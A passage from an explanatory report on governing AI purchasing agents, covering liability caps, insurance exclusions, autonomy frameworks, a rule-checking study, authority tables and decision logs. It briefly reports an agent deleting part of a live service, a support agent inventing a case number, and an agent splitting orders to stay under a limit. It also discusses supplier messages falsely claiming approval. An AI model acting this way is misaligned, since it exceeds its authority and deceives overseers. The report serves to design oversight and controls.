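Who holds the records also matters. In Moffatt's case, Rivers assumed that the evidence Air Canada failed to provide would not have helped it. A manufacturer might ask a court to assume the same about a vendor that withholds its logs, but the vendor could make the same argument if the manufacturer had deleted its own. Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to sign contracts that require vendors to give them access to decision logs and cooperate in audits.

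### The vendors' case for caps

Vendors have good reasons to limit their liability. The customer usually controls the data, decides how much the agent may spend and chooses whether a person approves large orders. Foley & Lardner, who advise manufacturers, acknowledge that many failures start in the data rather than the model. A vendor with unlimited liability would have to cover losses caused by problems in warehouses and data feeds that it can't inspect.

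The vendor would also have to raise its price. If it has 200 customers who each pay £150,000 a year, its annual revenue is £30 million. If one customer in 20 loses £2 million each year, the vendor would have to cover £20 million in claims. It would need to charge each customer another £100,000, so careful customers would be paying for careless ones. A single faulty update that caused the same loss at 20 customers would cost the vendor £40 million, more than its current annual revenue. If that bankrupted the vendor, customers would recover little of their losses, even if it had promised unlimited cover.

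On the other hand, a low cap weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent large losses, because the vendor pays the same £150,000 whether a fault costs the customer £200,000 or £2 million. The vendor is the only party that can correct the model for everyone, and may see the same error at several customers before any of them notices a pattern. A fairer contract might keep a low cap for faults in the customer's data and set a higher one for faults in the vendor's software. Foley & Lardner recommend more realistic caps, exceptions to the exclusion of consequential loss, and a requirement for the vendor to carry suitable insurance.

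### Insurers withdraw

That insurance may become harder to find. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They remove general liability cover for various combinations of bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

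These exclusions would make little difference in the case of the surplus motors, because the loss there is financial and involves no injury or property damage. They could matter in another of Foley & Lardner's scenarios, where an agent reroutes temperature-sensitive goods through extreme heat or cold and spoils them. If the spoiled goods hurt someone, the manufacturer might have no cover for the claim.

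The insurer Berkley has a much broader exclusion, which removes cover for almost any use or development of AI under several types of policy. These include errors and omissions insurance, which pays for claims about a firm's professional mistakes. A vendor with this exclusion in its policy might have to pay for an agent's error from its own funds, so a customer that negotiates a £2 million cap should also ask to see the vendor's policy.

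It is unclear how many insurers have adopted the new wording. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he did not know. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* cites industry estimates that a large majority of new commercial forms include it. The article also reports that insurers have almost no record of past losses to use in setting prices. Some insurers may still offer cover for an extra premium. Jones Day (2026) suggests that existing cyber or property insurance may cover a company's own losses when a logistics platform fails and disrupts its supply chain. An agent's order for twice as many motors as the company needs is not that kind of failure, since the platform worked and the order went through.

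## Setting an agent's authority in advance

A limit on order size could have kept the manufacturer from buying 10,000 surplus motors. Regulators and researchers have proposed several ways to state in advance what an agent may decide, but there is little evidence yet of how well these methods work.

### Levels, limits and scores

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), describes five levels of autonomy. The DRCF is made up of four UK regulators covering competition, financial services, data protection and communications. A "tool" does only what someone asks in the moment, such as summarising a document. An "assistant" plans a few steps and proposes actions, but a person carries them out. An "operator" handles a whole task, such as an expense claim, once someone authorises it. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant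 prompting but needs approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" makes decisions and manages resources with little human help.

In March 2026 the DRCF considered the top two levels mostly theoretical. A month later Luna was hiring staff and ordering stock for a shop, which sounds much like a collaborator's work. The scale's more lasting problem is that it gives a whole system one level. A replenishment agent may act as an operator when it places small orders but as an assistant when it proposes large ones, so a purchasing manager cannot tell from its level how much it may spend. The regulators recommend clear thresholds for human approval, and they imagine a retailer's agent that can change orders and apply discounts within preset spending limits. However, they suggest no amounts, and their paper is not regulatory policy.

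Singapore launched a more detailed framework in January 2026, which its digital ministry called the first comprehensive guide of its kind (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Companies can choose whether to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The May version is *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

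IMDA's framework distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the extent to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. One agent might choose how to investigate faults but be unable to change anything, while another could change anything but only with approval at every step. Unhelpfully, the framework also uses "authority" to mean action-space. By that definition, Kiro had the authority to delete part of a live Amazon service because its permissions allowed it. But elsewhere the framework treats an action as unauthorised if company policy required the agent to escalate it.

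In July 2026 Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, drew the distinction more clearly. For them, authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. They calculate an autonomy score from the agent's behaviour:

AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

IR is the share of tasks that the agent sets itself, CR is the share on which it consults someone, and the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that sets itself 12 of its 20 tasks and consults someone on 5 scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.675. An agent that sets itself 7 of 20 and never consults anyone also scores 0.675, although most companies would worry more about the second. The score also gives a question about a £90 order the same weight as one about a £90,000 order.

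The researchers tested the score in 240 ten-week runs of the Beer Game. They varied one company's prompt at a time, from putting the user in charge of every decision to letting the user only watch. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear relationship for the other two companies. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that companies close to the consumer may benefit from tighter human oversight. But their simulated user automatically approved every request, so human judgement could not have improved any order.

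The score therefore measures how often an agent asks, not whether anyone considers the answer. It could still show a change in behaviour. If an agent consulted someone on 30% of its tasks in March and 5% in June, a manager should find out why.

| Proposal | What it describes | Who answers for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRCF | The autonomy of a whole system, on five levels | The organisation, under existing law |
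| IMDA | What the agent can do, and how freely it decides | The organisation, which divides duties among leaders, product teams, security teams and users |
| Trumpler and colleagues | How often the agent sets its own tasks and consults others | No one in particular |

IMDA gives the most help with accountability. In one of its examples, the accounting firm PwC appoints a "use case owner" who remains accountable for the responsible use of a system that drafts reports. A purchasing agent needs such an owner, but it also needs limits specific enough to settle whether it may place a particular order.

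### Seven rules for a supermarket's agents

One option is to write the agent's limits as rules that it consults before acting. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Flowr, the ordering system for supermarket chains. Before each call to the language model, software adds the relevant rules to the prompt. The model then states what it intends to do, checks this against the rules and decides whether to proceed, correct the plan or escalate it to a person.

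One of seven rules prohibited irreversible actions, such as purchase orders, without human confirmation. Others required approval for orders above $10,000 and limited contact to suppliers in a verified registry. The researchers ran four scenarios ten times each, varying the wording.

| Scenario | Correct response | Correct runs | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieve sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 | 0.4 s |
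| Place a $45,000 order | Escalate | 9 of 10 | 0.7 s |
| Contact an unverified supplier | Switch to a verified one | 9 of 10 | 0.9 s |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 | 0.6 s |

In total the agents made 38 of 40 decisions correctly, and the check added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. The disruption scenario worked like this:

1. A signal reports a supplier disruption. This activates a temporary rule that a person must review every change of supplier, whatever its value.
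2. Software adds the temporary rule to the replenishment agent's prompt, alongside the permanent ones.
3. The agent plans to replace the disrupted supplier with another from the verified registry.
4. It compares the plan with the rules. The registry rule would allow the replacement, but the temporary rule requires a review.
5. The agent stops and sends the supply chain manager a message with the circumstances, the proposed replacement and its reasoning.
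6. The manager reviews the proposal, and the log keeps a record of the agent's decision.

The procedure depends on the signal in step 1. If a supplier simply stops delivering and nobody reports it, the temporary rule stays off.

It is also unclear how much the temporary rule contributed. The general rule about irreversible actions already covered commitments to suppliers, so the agent might have escalated anyway. That rule also required confirmation for every purchase order, so the $10,000 limit had little effect. None of the scenarios involved a small order that the agent could place by itself. A proper test of the limit would include orders just below and just above it, such as $9,900 and $10,100.

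Ten runs per scenario are also too few to estimate a failure rate. If one run in ten fails, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Bandara and colleagues compared the agents with an unchecked version only to measure the delay, so they do not show how many mistakes the check prevented.

### When a model interprets its own limits

In both failures, the agent had the right rules and recognised the conflict, but still reached the wrong conclusion. The researchers compare this to a person rationalising a breach of the rules. Yet ordinary software could have checked a $45,000 order against a $10,000 limit correctly every time. If the agent really misjudged one such order in ten, a company that placed 200 of them a year would have about 20 misjudged, worth $900,000 in total.

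The rules' wording may have made this easier. Bandara and colleagues recommend stating a reason with each rule, because people comply more consistently with rules they understand. Their $10,000 rule therefore ends "because high-value orders carry significant financial risk". A model could conclude that a large order from a reliable supplier carries little risk and that the rule does not apply. The researchers did not test the rules without the reasons.

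Outsiders can also try to influence the model. The model receives both its rules and suppliers' messages as text, so it might accept a false claim that a manager has already approved an order. The researchers acknowledge that their system has no dedicated protection against such manipulation.

For high-risk actions, IMDA prefers limits that the model cannot reinterpret. A company should make a tool unavailable to an agent rather than tell the agent not to use it. In purchasing, this could mean that the order system rejects any order above £10,000 unless a manager's approval is on file. Bandara and colleagues cite AgentSpec, an existing system of this type, which checks an agent's actions against formal rules outside the model. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay.

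They argue that such systems cannot deal with situations that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, whereas a model can apply a rule's purpose to a new case. Their evidence is the unverified supplier scenario, in which someone had manipulated the request. But software could have caught this by looking up the supplier in the registry, and the agent got it wrong once in ten runs. The argument is stronger for questions that no list or number can settle, such as whether one product is a fair substitute for another.

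A company can use both methods if the model can only make the limits stricter. The agent may then ask for approval when the software would let it act, but it can never act without approval when the software requires it. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding fixed enforcement where a company needs certainty.

Software limits can fail too, as Amazon's did with Kiro. IMDA advises companies to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the system blocks them. It also says that people should not give an agent more access than they have themselves. Kiro would have met this rule, since it had exactly its engineer's permissions. IMDA's principle of least privilege would have helped more, because it gives an agent only the access its task requires.

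### An authority table for a replenishment agent

Here is an invented table for an agent that restocks a chain of shops.

| Order | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Up to £10,000, approved supplier | The agent |
| Up to £10,000, any other supplier | A manager |
| Over £10,000 and up to £50,000 | A manager |
| Over £50,000 | A director |

The purchasing system can enforce every row, because each depends only on an amount and a list of suppliers. The amount has to be the whole commitment, so a contract for £900 a month over three years counts as £32,400. The table also needs a named owner who is authorised to spend at least as much as the agent.

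Now suppose the agent orders £9,000 of stock from an approved supplier every day from Monday to Friday. Each order is within the agent's limit, so no manager sees it, but together they commit the company to £45,000, which would have needed a manager's approval as a single order. Daily restocking can produce this pattern without any attempt to avoid the limit, but an agent instructed to keep the shelves full might also split a large order after the system rejects it.

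A cumulative limit solves this. Here the agent may also commit no more than £25,000 in any seven days.

| Day | Order | Total so far | Who decides with only a limit per order | Who decides with both limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | £9,000 | £9,000 | Agent | Agent |
| Tuesday | £9,000 | £18,000 | Agent | Agent |
| Wednesday | £9,000 | £27,000 | Agent | Manager |
| Thursday | £9,000 | £36,000 | Agent | Manager |
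| Friday | £9,000 | £45,000 | Agent | Manager |

The company has to decide which orders count towards the same spending limit. If it keeps a separate total for each supplier, an agent can order £9,000 from each of five suppliers. Separate totals for each agent would let five agents order £9,000 each. If the limit resets every Monday, an agent could spend £25,000 on Sunday and the same again the next day. The software also has to add each order to the total before sending it, or several simultaneous orders could all pass the check even though together they exceed the limit.

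Managers also need a cumulative limit, because a manager who approves two £30,000 orders has committed £60,000 without a director's approval. The approval request should show the running total, since Wednesday's £9,000 looks harmless to someone who can't see the £18,000 that came before it.

IMDA describes a cumulative limit in use at Terminal 3, a data privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside the director's authorisation. Payroll suits this method because the company knows the total almost exactly in advance. Demand for stock is less predictable, so good ceilings, including the budget limits in the Beer Game, are harder to set.

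Some important decisions involve little money. The distributor's hospital order had a total margin of £200, so a table based on value would have let the agent send the hospital nothing. A separate row for stock shortages would cover such cases.

Dayos, a business software company, sorted its IT support requests by consequences instead of cost, according to IMDA. It scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. It proposes fixes for another 30%, which an engineer must approve, and leaves the riskiest 10% to people.

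Even this table leaves room for interpretation. It lists "access requests" as automated and "permission modifications" as off limits to the agent, although granting access often means changing a permission. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so the example shows how to build such a table but not how well it works.

### What the decision log must hold

The log in the Flowr test recorded the agent, its intended action, the rules it received, its reasoning, its decision and the time. Nobody could alter earlier entries. The log shows which rule the agent claimed to follow, but not who approved an escalated order or what information that person saw.

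A fuller entry for Wednesday's order might look like this:

| Item | Entry | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Its own account name, the model version and the full prompt | Whether a replay gives the same answer |
| Inputs | Stock count, sales forecast and quotes, in the order received | Whether bad data or list order affected the choice |
| Proposed action | 450 units at £20 | What the agent tried to do |
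| Stated reason | Stock will run out on Sunday | Whether the reason fits the inputs |
| Authority | Version 12 of the table, its owner, and £18,000 already committed | Which limit applied that day |
| Software check | Held, because the total would reach £27,000 | Whether the limit worked |
| Human review | The manager's name, the screen shown, 2 minutes 10 seconds, approved | Who decided, and on what information |
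| Result | Order number and supplier's confirmation | Whether the order went through |

The purchasing system should write the last three items itself, because an agent can misreport what it did, as Facebook's support agent did when it invented a case number. The system should also log the orders it blocks. If an agent that rarely reaches its limit does so ten times in a day, its data feed may have failed.

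IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity and recording whether it acts independently or for a particular person. The people who can change the authority table should not be able to edit the log, or they could hide a change they made after an order went wrong.

Full prompts can contain personal information, and the DRCF says organisations may use only as much personal data as a task requires. This is rarely a problem when an agent orders tinned tomatoes, but a log of decisions about hospital patients would need tighter control over who can read it and how long the hospital keeps it.

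### Slow approvals and unforeseen cases

The rule check adds 0.65 seconds, which hardly matters in purchasing, but a manager's approval may take hours. Flowr's temporary rule sends every change of supplier to a person during a disruption, when there are the most changes to review. If a port closure requires 80 changes and a manager spends six minutes on each, the last one waits about eight hours, much as Waymo's cars waited for confirmation in the blackout.

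Managers could approve backup suppliers in advance and let the agent use them for 48 hours after a disruption begins, up to a set total. The agent could also reserve stock under terms that allow free cancellation while it waits for an answer.

IMDA suggests that systems refuse an action by default when no supervisor is available. This is sensible for a bank transfer, but refusing a hospital's oxygen order could do more harm than placing it. The authority table should therefore name a deputy and state what happens if the deputy does not answer either.

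No table covers every situation, but the same default can apply when an agent attempts a type of action the company has no policy for. That default does not help when a familiar action is taken in new circumstances, such as an £8,000 order for a product that its manufacturer recalled that morning. IMDA also proposes human approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A similar check could catch an order twice the normal size, but not an ordinary order for a recalled product. An agent that had read the recall notice might catch it, which is a good reason to let agents escalate on their own judgement as well.

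Approvals can also become routine, a problem the DRCF calls "consent fatigue". One remedy is to ask less often. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without approval, and permission to edit them lasts for a whole session. Approval to run a command can be permanent within a project. One approval may then cover later actions that the user never considered, although CodeBuddy asks again if a command looks suspicious.

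IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is as ambiguous here as at the Home Office, but a company could learn more by planting errors. Suppose it adds 20 wrong orders to the approval queue over a year, with a safeguard to stop them reaching suppliers, and managers reject 8. The managers probably catch only about 40% of real mistakes of the same kind. Lowering the agent's limit would then send them more orders to approve without reading, so the company should first give them fewer orders and more time for each.
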